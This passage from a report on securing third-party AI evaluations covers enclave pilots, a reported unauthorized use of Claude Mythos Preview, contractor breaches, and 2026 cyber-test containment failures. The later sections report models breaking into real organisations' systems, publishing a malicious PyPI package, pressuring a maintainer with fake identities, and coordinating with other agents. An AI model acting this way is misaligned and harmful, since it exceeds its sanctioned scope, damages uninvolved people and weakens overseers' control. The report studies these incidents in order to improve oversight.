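3. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip signs the full set of hashes.
4. Each party compares the signed hashes with the ones it expects. It can work these out by rebuilding the software from public source code, or rely on someone else who has done so. This check is called attestation.
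5. Both parties review and approve the code that will run. The developer then sends its weights and the contractor sends its questions, all encrypted.
6. The enclave runs the test in encrypted memory and releases the results to whichever party they agreed on. It then shuts down and destroys the memory key.

The fifth step is awkward because the code itself can contain trade secrets. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The contractor doesn't learn how the developer's code works, but it knows the code can't copy its questions.

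### What the enclave pilots tested

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reported the first pilot in 2024, which involved the nonprofit OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic. The parties used GPT-2 (a small public model from 2019) and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. Approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The tester could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would not accept for a real product.

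On 27 August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test with real secrets, the Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite pilot, which ran on a single specialised chip. One evaluator, the AI auditing nonprofit AVERI, used prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons that no model had ever processed. Some concerned chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards. The other evaluator, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, used its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined, Google DeepMind couldn't see the responses either.

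The pilot protected hazardous findings less than it protected weights and test questions, because AVERI decrypted the outputs for its staff to judge. If the model had given a correct answer about a pathogen, AVERI would have had to store it as carefully as any other contractor would, and Google wouldn't have known that the answer existed. An enclave could grade the answers inside and release only the scores, which would keep dangerous text from getting out but would also prevent experts from checking the grading.

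A dishonest tester could also hide real attack questions among the test questions, and the developer wouldn't see them. The developer can limit this by approving the code, capping the number of questions and releasing only scores.

The guarantee against snooping depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not working together to break it. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the design intends. AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of Google's code, because some of it was too hard to rewrite using only open components. Outsiders also couldn't fully rebuild part of the operating system to check its fingerprint, because each build used private signing keys.

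Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, reports a slowdown of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. The survey also notes that users must still trust the cloud provider to protect the hardware from physical attack. The largest models need many chips working together, and the 2024 pilot's report warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), secure testing in enclaves is nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but current hardware may not be secure enough for countries to rely on when checking each other.

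That is a much harder test than most contractors face. For a small firm asking a model private questions, an enclave with these flaws is probably still safer than sending the questions unprotected. The main burdens are now legal agreements and code review, which a ten-person firm may find harder to manage than the technology. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and plans to use the results for voluntary standards, which could save each firm from repeating the work.

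| Design | Status | What it still exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries on the developer's servers | Routine | Questions to the developer; outputs and keys to theft from the contractor |
| Tests of internal states through an API | Proposed; no known outside pilot on a closed model as of January 2026 | The same, plus clues about the model's design |
| Supervised rooms | Routine in other industries, limited use in AI | Questions to the developer; whatever testers remember |
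| Enclaves | Piloted with one small commercial model on one chip | Outputs, if the tester receives them; secrets, if the hardware or unchecked code fails |

Other methods are further from practical use. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove a fact about its model without revealing anything else, but *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that such proofs need to become more efficient before they are practical at scale. Homomorphic encryption would let a computer work on data without decrypting it, though Tlaie and Farrell considered it far from ready for modern language models.

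### Does security become an excuse?

Each of these controls gives a developer another reason to refuse access. The developer usually decides how secure a contractor must be and whether the contractor meets that standard, and it may not want to know what a deeper test would find. Even a developer acting in good faith may refuse, because an employee who approves access may be blamed for a leak but is unlikely to be blamed for a test that was too shallow to find anything.

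According to Hurel and colleagues, developers already restrict access because of security worries, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. Testing time is also short. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a security assessment had taken three of those days, the testing might have been safer, but the evaluators might have found much less. Some faults, such as backdoors, are also very hard to find through prompts and outputs alone, however much the developer discloses about the model.

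Charnock and colleagues reply that security and deep access conflict less than developers fear. Developers can provide much of the deeper access through an API, set accounts to expire automatically, and use non-disclosure agreements to cover what testers learn. A developer reluctant to share documents can offer deeper access to the model instead, or the reverse, although neither fully replaces the other. They think developers can already offer AL2 with these safeguards.

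The argument is strong for protecting weights but weaker for protecting findings. The same paper warns that fine-tuning can produce datasets and ways around safeguards that would help attackers if they were stored insecurely, and it suggests giving high-risk reports only to evaluators with strong security. An API keeps the weights safe from a firm with poor storage, but it doesn't protect the transcripts the firm downloads. The paper also supports its safeguards mainly by citing their use in other industries, where the secrets are different.

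In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues start from a trade-off familiar from arms control. The information outsiders need to check a promise is often dangerous to share. They propose that developers give auditors deeper access under tighter security, with fast independent mediation of disputes. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, they recommend that auditors draw an "adverse inference", treating the refusal as evidence against the developer. Financial auditors already have standards for this.

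This would discourage developers from refusing, but someone has to decide what counts as a good reason to refuse. If the Berlin firm really does keep transcripts on unencrypted laptops, the developer is right to refuse, and an adverse inference would punish the developer for the firm's failings. A contractor that hopes for more work from the same developer may also hesitate to draw that inference. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors. If it covered information security, a developer couldn't easily claim that an accredited firm was too careless to trust.

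Until such a programme exists, a developer that refuses access on security grounds could at least name the missing control. The testing firm could then fix the problem or do the affected part of the test in the developer's supervised room. Confidentiality terms also need a limit. Tlaie and Farrell say legal safeguards shouldn't weaken whistleblower protections.

Money affects who can meet the requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that even its most basic level of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. That budget could easily cover hardware keys and a few locked-down laptops. A nonprofit that tests models for free has no such budget, so a developer that wants its help might have to supply the equipment.

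### How much the experts could know

Hurel and colleagues had few real cases to work from. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that developers disclose few incidents, and many of their examples don't involve third-party testing. They don't report how far the 39 experts disagreed about any rating, so a MEDIUM could mean that everyone chose MEDIUM or that half chose HIGH and half LOW. The experts included developers' staff, who know the systems best, but developers and evaluators have opposing interests in how much access outsiders get.

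The papers also provide less independent support for each other than their number suggests. *Frontier AI Auditing* has at least five co-authors who are thanked in the RUSI study, two who also co-wrote Charnock's paper, and four who reported the Gemini pilot. The RUSI study also took its access levels from Charnock and colleagues. Such overlap is normal in a small field, and these are probably the right people to ask. But if they share a blind spot, such as thinking more about stolen models than about stolen transcripts, another of their papers may not reveal it.

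Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to collect data on which threats occur and which controls work, and then to revise the ratings. For the revised ratings to suit small firms, the data would need to include each evaluator's size, because the matrix currently gives a ten-person nonprofit the same ratings as a consultancy with thousands of staff and its own security department.

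## Case reports of unreleased models leaking through outside parties

A few months after the RUSI workshops, a prominent real case involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and someone who had evaluated the company's models as a contractor.

### The Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but held it back from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could fix their own systems first.

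Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private channel on the chat service Discord had been using the model since the day of the announcement. A Slashdot discussion page with the same title quotes more of the article. The channel's members looked for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that searched public websites for details developers had left exposed.

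One member of the group had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models, and so had permission to use some of them and the evaluation software. To find Mythos, the group reportedly made an educated guess at its online address, based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. That person told Bloomberg that a breach at Mercor, a company that supplies training data, had revealed the format.

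The group then used the model regularly. According to the same person, the group asked for things like simple websites and avoided cybersecurity prompts so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The person also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Bloomberg received screenshots and a live demonstration as proof of access.

Bloomberg's source seems to be the worker whose access the group used, who would have an obvious reason to describe the group as harmless hobbyists. The live demonstration is strong evidence that the group could use Mythos, but it is no evidence of what they had typed into it during the previous two weeks.

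Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The company said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

| Claim | Who made it | Anthropic's statement in April |
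|---|---|---|
| Outsiders used Mythos from 7 April | Bloomberg's source, supported by documents and a demonstration | Investigating |
| They got in through a contractor worker's access | Bloomberg's source | Investigating a report about a vendor's environment |
| The activity stayed within that environment | Anthropic | No sign that it went further |
| Data from Mercor helped them find the model | Bloomberg's source | Didn't address it |
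| They avoided cybersecurity prompts | Bloomberg's source | Didn't address it |
| They could use other unreleased models | Bloomberg's source | Didn't address it |

The later outcome is poorly documented. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its article. According to a June article from The Verge, reposted on Techyes, the group had access for two weeks before Anthropic discovered the breach and cut it off. Bloomberg's article came out two weeks after 7 April, so Anthropic may well have learned of the breach from the journalists. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the results of its investigation.

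In June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Mythos and its consumer version, Fable 5, to US citizens. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the order came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported that the group had supposedly used a jailbreak found by Amazon, but that the evidence for this was unclear. It also reported that Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. None of these reports links the suspicion to the Discord group or to a testing contractor.

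The White House had also asked Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, over alleged ties to China. According to Tom's Hardware, SK Telecom was an authorised customer, and Anthropic revoked its access at once. The dispute was over whether SK Telecom should be a customer, and nothing had leaked.

### Whether the vendor was a testing firm

Nobody has publicly established this. Bloomberg withheld the company's name for security reasons, and Anthropic hasn't named it either.

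SiliconANGLE described the worker's employer as a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The passages from Bloomberg mention only a company for which the person had done contract work "evaluating Anthropic's AI models". That could mean testing whether a model can explain how to make a weapon, or reading two chatbot answers and marking the better one, which data suppliers pay large numbers of people to do.

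Other accounts describe the access differently. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* cites unnamed people who linked the activity to an external development platform. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) reports that the group exploited shared accounts and API keys at vendors with access for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). Hackread attributes this to Bloomberg, but the passages on Slashdot don't contain it. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes the Financial Review's more cautious summary that developers often use contractors for model testing and that it wasn't clear which vendor was involved.

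The vendor was quite possibly a testing contractor, as this report uses the term, and the worker probably did evaluation of some kind. The vendor's size is unknown, so the case is weak evidence that small firms are the problem.

### Which control failed

If the reporting is accurate, the most important failure was a missing permission check. Anyone can guess an address, but the system should have refused the request because an account set up to evaluate one model had no reason to open another. Under the principle of least privilege, opening Mythos would have required a separate permission.

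Outsiders can't tell who was at fault for the unauthorized access to Mythos. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) attributed the weakness to a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls of a vendor with credentials, and called it a vendor security failure as much as a failure of model governance. But a developer normally decides which accounts can open which model, and a contractor can't easily enforce a limit that the developer hasn't set. The vendor had more control over whether its worker could share access with friends.

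Several of the other controls discussed earlier would probably have done little to stop the leak. A curious enthusiast with no criminal record would pass an ordinary background check. Hardware security keys don't help when the worker takes part willingly, as this one seems to have done. Allowing logins only from the vendor's own network might have helped, at least against group members who worked elsewhere.

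Monitoring the content of prompts wouldn't have caught much either, since a request for a simple website looks innocent. A check on who was connecting could have raised an alarm at the first request. How the case is classified also depends on whether the worker's contract was still running. If it had ended, the case involves what Hurel and colleagues call access persistence as well as something close to credential compromise. The Next Web described the person as a current employee of the contractor, while Bloomberg's wording allows that the work had already ended.

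### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Its breach therefore belongs in a different category from a leak at a firm that tests models for dangerous abilities.

The attack began when a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. The code collected login credentials from the machines that installed it. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that programmers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, and that its maintainers removed the code within hours of its discovery.

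Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and that outside investigators were at work, but it didn't confirm what the attackers took. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Reports that customers' datasets and secret projects had leaked were unconfirmed, according to Nolan.

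After the breach at Mercor, Meta suspended its work with the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic, also customers, began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The breach also led to a class action lawsuit affecting more than 40,000 people.

Nolan's article appeared on 2 April, five days before the Discord group reportedly reached Mythos. The format of a web address seems minor compared with four terabytes of stolen files, and a firm would probably rank it among its least sensitive information. It was useful only because someone in the group already had a contractor's access. The claim that Mercor's data supplied the format rests on one anonymous person, and the group had other places to look, including a publicly accessible database where Anthropic had left details of Mythos. Fortune first learned that the model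 existed from that database.

Mercor was three years old and valued at $10 billion, and it had raised $350 million the previous October. That funding didn't protect it from a flaw in software that thousands of other companies also used. A ten-person testing firm could easily use the same library, and its testing software holds the kind of credentials the malicious code searched for. The firm could reduce the risk by waiting before installing updates and by using keys that expire quickly.

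### Earlier leaks

Leaks through outside parties began well before Mythos. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. It gave the weights to many people at many institutions, and about a week after the release someone posted a link to them on the forum 4chan. Hobbyists soon had the smallest version running on laptops. Few if any testing contractors hold weights now, so they are unlikely to be the source of a leak like this.

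The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, this time through a customer. An anonymous user posted a model on Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed it behaved much like Mistral's own. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. Mensch also said the copy carried a watermark, which can help a developer trace a leak only after the weights are out.

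In November 2024, some artists whom OpenAI had invited to try its video generator Sora before release leaked access to it in protest. They thought the company was using them for unpaid testing and publicity, so they put up a public web page that let anyone generate videos through their access. OpenAI closed early access after about three hours. The artists were testers in a loose sense, but their job was to give creative feedback, and they had no findings about weapons that could leak.

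In July 2025 Business Insider reported that Surge AI, a data supplier, had left working documents for an Anthropic project in an online folder that anyone with the link could open. The documents included a list of websites that Surge's workers could and couldn't use. No model leaked, and the exposure was embarrassing rather than dangerous. But the same mistake, which requires no attacker, would be much more serious with a folder of transcripts from a helpful-only model.

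| Case | What leaked | Who held it | Cause | Time to discovery | Who discovered it | Control most likely to have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Approved researchers | Someone shared a copy | Public at once, about a week after release | Forum users | Keeping the weights on Meta's servers |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an older model | Customer | Employee shared a copy | Days | Online users, then Mistral confirmed it | Keeping the weights on Mistral's servers |
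| Sora, 2024 | Use of the model | Artists testing it | Deliberate protest | Public at once, closed in about three hours | The artists announced it | Limits on where and how often each account could connect |
| Surge AI, 2025 | Project documents | Data supplier | Open folder | Unknown | Journalists | Access limited to named people |
| Mercor, 2026 | Company data; customers' secrets unconfirmed | Data supplier | Malicious code in shared software | Not public | Not public; a gang later published samples | Delayed updates, short-lived credentials |
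| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of the model | Worker at an unnamed vendor, possibly a tester | Misused access and a guessed address | About two weeks, as reported | Probably journalists | Separate permission for each model |

Only the Sora case definitely involved people whom a developer had asked to test a model, and they weren't a firm. The leaks from the customer and the researchers exposed more, because they had model weights. Customers may also give far more people access than testing firms do. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the Glasswing companies probably had access to Mythos. A small testing firm might have four logins, so even if each of those users were several times more likely to leak than an engineer at a large bank, most of the risk could still come from customers.

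### No confirmed leak of hazardous findings

No public report has confirmed the leak or theft of a testing contractor's hazardous findings, such as transcripts with correct advice on a pathogen or files of working jailbreaks.

The May 2026 attack on METR's systems failed. The Irregular incidents harmed outsiders through badly isolated tests rather than leaked findings. In the Mythos case, the group was reportedly able to use a model, but no account mentions test results.

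The absence of known cases is mildly reassuring, because somebody would probably have noticed if criminals had been selling evaluators' transcripts in bulk. That absence is much weaker evidence against someone having copied a single file.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

The cases became public mostly because someone wanted attention or left the material in plain view. The people who leaked LLaMA, Mistral's model and Sora posted them publicly. Lapsus$ published samples because it wanted money. The Mythos group gave a journalist a demonstration. An intelligence service that got hold of a contractor's login would instead keep quiet and go on using it.

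Lindner went further and concluded that if a random Discord group had reached Mythos, China must have too. This is a guess that no public evidence supports, although the intruders who get noticed do tend to be the ones who make the least effort to hide.

The victim of a leak also has reasons to say nothing. A contractor that admits to a leak may lose its customers, and its contract may forbid it to tell the public. The law often doesn't require leaks to be reported. California's reporting rule, for example, wouldn't cover the Mythos case as reported.

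A company can miss incidents even when it searches for them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff came across that set in August while preparing records for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, dating from January. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had a full record of what its models did, but a contractor checking whether someone copied a file months ago may have no record at all, since copying leaves the original in place.

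Public cases can also be exaggerated. Lapsus$ had strong reason to overstate how much it stole, and the Discord group may not have had the other models it claimed to have. A count of headlines would include both claims even if they were false.

Nobody outside the industry knows how many contractors test AI models, how many people at each have access, or how long they have it. Without those figures, outsiders can't turn a count of leaks into a rate. One leak a year would be alarming if there were 20 contractors but fairly good if there were 2,000.

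The lack of known leaks of hazardous findings proves little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 30 contractors each held such findings for two years, a total of 60 contractor-years, and no leak became public. When an event hasn't happened in *n* observations, statisticians often put the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate at about 3/*n*, which here is 3/60, or 5% per contractor per year. This assumes that every leak becomes public. If only one in five does, the upper limit rises to 25%, and the same record would be consistent with contractors each leaking something about once every four years on average.

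## Case reports of failed test environments in 2026

The best-documented failures at AI evaluators in 2026 were failures of containment rather than leaks. The barriers that should keep a test from affecting anything outside it failed during hacking tests, and models reached the real internet and broke into the computers of organisations unconnected to the tests.

### How a capture-the-flag test works

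The incidents at Irregular and UK AISI began with capture-the-flag exercises, a common way to measure hacking skill. The tester sets up a small network, invents a company that owns it, and hides some secret text, the "flag", on one of the machines. The model gets a machine on which it can run commands and a prompt describing the scenario. It succeeds if it breaks in and retrieves the flag. The tester doesn't prescribe a method, because the aim is to find out which methods the model can come up with. A cyber range is a more elaborate version, with a simulated network that resembles a real organisation's.

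The prompt and the network are separate, and different organisations may be responsible for them. The prompt can therefore describe the model as offline while the network has an open connection to the internet. In that case, nothing stops the model from attacking a real company.

Developers usually switch off their filters against hacking for these tests. In the Irregular tests, Anthropic's models kept their ordinary safety training and weren't helpful-only versions.

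### The break-ins during Irregular's tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have got online. Six of those runs, all involving test environments at Irregular, had led to break-ins at three organisations. The earliest of the six was in April. A fourth incident, in January, brought the total to seven runs.

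According to every prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. None of the prompts limited where the model could look for the flag.

In one exercise, the invented company had the same name as a real website. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

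In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one organisation's web application, but stopped when it concluded the target was real. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

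The first three incidents relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Ordinary criminals might also have been able to break into these organisations, but none of the organisations had agreed to be tested.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Irregular reported incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, but it runs at least thousands of simulations before a typical release. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and the runs were independent, a batch of 5,000 would have a 39% chance of at least one incident. The true chance is probably lower, because Irregular's figure is an upper limit and because the incidents cluster, with four of Anthropic's first six runs attacking the same company.

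Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. The Claude runs that led to break-ins each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so the longest would have taken nearly half of even a 72-hour evaluation, leaving little time to read the transcript before the results were due. But short deadlines can't explain why nobody noticed the break-ins later, since Anthropic still had the transcripts months afterwards.

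Three other developers, OpenAI, Meta and Google, had incidents in Irregular's tests. OpenAI's case, mentioned earlier, also involved a clash of names. According to a CNN report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems, and it blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google's case became public last. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May and had stopped each time it recognised that the company was real.

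Nobody has published a total number of victims. Irregular wrote that models from several customers had targeted the same real domain, so adding up the developers' disclosures could count one company more than once.

### Who told whom, and when

| Incident | When it happened | Who detected it | Notice between tester and developer | Notice to victims | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | One in January, three from April onwards | Anthropic, on 24 July; the January case in August | Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July | From 27 July | 30 July; the January case on 9 September |
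| OpenAI's model at Irregular | Not public | Apparently Irregular | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| Meta's model at Irregular | Not public | Not public | Late July, according to Irregular | Not public | 5 August |
| Google's model at Irregular | May | Not public | Late July, according to Irregular | Date not public | 18 September |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at UK AISI | 25 to 28 July | UK AISI, on 28 July | UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August; date for Anthropic not public | GitHub before publication; dates for others not public | 4 August |

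The first known warning about Irregular's tests came from Anthropic, one of its customers. Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by Friday. On Monday it told Irregular, which hadn't known that the machines were online. Two days later, Irregular warned OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that Irregular told all four developers in late July, but Anthropic's account shows that Anthropic told Irregular first.

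Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations Claude had broken into, and neither had detected the break-in. Whoever Claude attacked in January can't have heard about it from Anthropic before August.

A strict deadline for breach notice wouldn't have shortened that delay, because nobody had discovered the problem and Irregular lacked a way to do so. Irregular may have met the 48-hour deadline from the earlier Berlin example, since it warned OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. The example clause would also have covered only notice from the contractor to the developer, but in this case the contractor needed to be told. Contracts should require notice in both directions, as Hurel and colleagues suggest by making notice a joint duty.

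Public disclosure was slower, with 50 days between Anthropic's announcement and Google's. Google confirmed the Gemini incidents after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

Irregular published its account on 14 August and wrote that it had waited for public comments from all relevant customers, but Google hadn't commented yet. In the same post, Irregular also wrote that it had waited for only "some of the relevant parties". A contractor bound by confidentiality can't easily name a silent customer, but readers in August had no way to know that a fourth developer was involved.

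### Irregular's explanation and its critics

Irregular blamed its internet access controls for most of the problems and human error for the choice of company name. It normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but its check missed this little-known website. The exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. The model's instructions gave the internal addresses of the correct target, and in most runs the model stayed on that target.

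Irregular also argued that hacking tests are hard to monitor because ordinary security software raises alarms about the attacks a model is supposed to carry out. *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (EconoTimes, November 2026) reported a simpler explanation from Dan Lahav, the company's chief executive. He told a Bloomberg conference that Irregular hadn't configured the isolation controls for the tests, and that it fixed the problem the same day. The known incidents began about six months before anyone found the fault.

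Security specialists criticized the August post. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that Irregular had offered three explanations for the name clash: it had made a mistake, the website was obscure, and new domains can appear after someone designs a test. Irregular's promise to recheck names continuously would directly address only the last. Woodward also complained that the post contained no dates, no names of people responsible for the fixes, and nothing an outsider could check.

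Woodward's objection to how Irregular counted incidents is especially strong. Irregular described the public disclosures as one issue that came from "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. An open internet connection could be the common cause, but a clash of names can't explain the package on PyPI. Irregular also gave no total, using words such as "a handful" instead.

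The criticism is less fair about notification. The Record reported that Irregular hadn't said whether it had notified the third parties, but Irregular wrote twice in its post that they had been told.

Justin Elze, of the security consultancy TrustedSec, thought Irregular should have solved the monitoring problem before selling its tests. This seems right for a test that is meant to be offline. Any connection to an outside address is then a fault, and a simple network rule can block it without anyone having to judge whether an attack looks legitimate. Monitoring is much harder when the tester allows internet access on purpose. Sabin cites an unnamed source who said that Irregular's evaluations typically had internet access and that the developers and Irregular weren't fully aligned on procedures. That could explain why Anthropic told a model that it was offline when it wasn't.

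Anthropic accepted part of the blame. It acknowledged that either side could have tested the connections beforehand or read the logs more carefully.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because Claude had kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September, the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards finishing the task and that their behaviour was reckless. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

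Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The experiments show why a contractor can't rely on the model to notice a missing barrier and stop.

### UK AISI and OpenAI

UK AISI had a similar failure, even though it is a government body with its own security team. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of an exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents (models working by themselves over many steps) took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

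In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real harm but thought several attempts had come close to succeeding.

Unlike Irregular, UK AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It hadn't told them not to use the connection for anything else. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. UK AISI had judged this level of access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and acknowledged that it hadn't revisited the decision quickly enough.

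On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July and gone on for up to three days. Luck helped, because Tor traffic stands out, and an agent that used only ordinary web connections might have taken longer to catch.

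According to OpenAI, UK AISI told it about the incident on 3 August, six days after detection and one day before both organisations published their accounts. Irregular had warned OpenAI faster, but UK AISI's report was much more useful to outsiders because UK AISI named the models, gave the number of runs and actions, and explained which of its own decisions had contributed to the incident.

UK AISI's 10 runs out of 122 can't be compared directly with Anthropic's six out of 141,006. All of UK AISI's agents had internet access, and their task was hard. Anthropic's total covers every run in which a model could have got online, and in many of them the model may never have tried to.

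In July, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, several days before OpenAI seems to have discovered that its models were involved. OpenAI was running the test itself, so a contractor's small size can't explain this failure.

Size may affect how quickly an organisation detects a problem. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) describes Irregular as a startup, and UK AISI's security team caught in days the kind of activity that went unnoticed at Irregular for months. But Anthropic is far larger than most testing firms and missed it too. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work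 earlier in the year, but this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact.

### One supplier, four developers

Constantin argues that four companies separately losing control of their models would raise questions about the models, whereas one faulty test environment raises questions about how developers manage their suppliers. Anthropic's later findings suggest that both questions matter. But the four developers' disclosures are evidence about only one contractor, so they shouldn't count as four separate contractor failures.

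When developers share a supplier, their incidents happen together, though not necessarily more often. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If four developers each use a different supplier and the faults are independent, the chance that all four have a problem in the same year is 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10 if they share a supplier. The average number of developers affected each year is 0.4 in both cases.

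A shared supplier can also spread a warning quickly. Once Anthropic had found the fault, Irregular could check its other customers' tests and warn them privately. Four separate suppliers with the same fault would each have had to find it themselves or read about it in Anthropic's announcement.

Confidentiality could slow those warnings, since a contractor may worry about revealing one customer's incident to another. Contracts could avoid this by letting the contractor warn all its customers about a fault in a shared environment without naming the customer that found it. Irregular has called for clearer ways for organisations to coordinate and for rules agreed in advance for sharing transcripts.

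Models from different developers can affect each other in a shared test. At UK AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another developer's agent had left in public. UK AISI also found an agent leaving messages that offered to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. A tester that runs several developers' models at once may therefore need to isolate them from each other as well as from the internet.

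These incidents can also give evaluators more sensitive data to store, because a transcript of a real break-in may contain the victim's passwords or customer records. Anthropic released a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI incident, but in July it held back the others to protect the organisations affected. A contractor that holds such material has to protect the information of people who never agreed to the test, as well as the developer's secrets.

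### What had changed by December 2026

Anthropic made the most detailed changes. It paused outside cyber tests of its pre-release models, and before resuming them asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these practices:

- run tests in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, keep API keys outside it, and check the set-up before each evaluation
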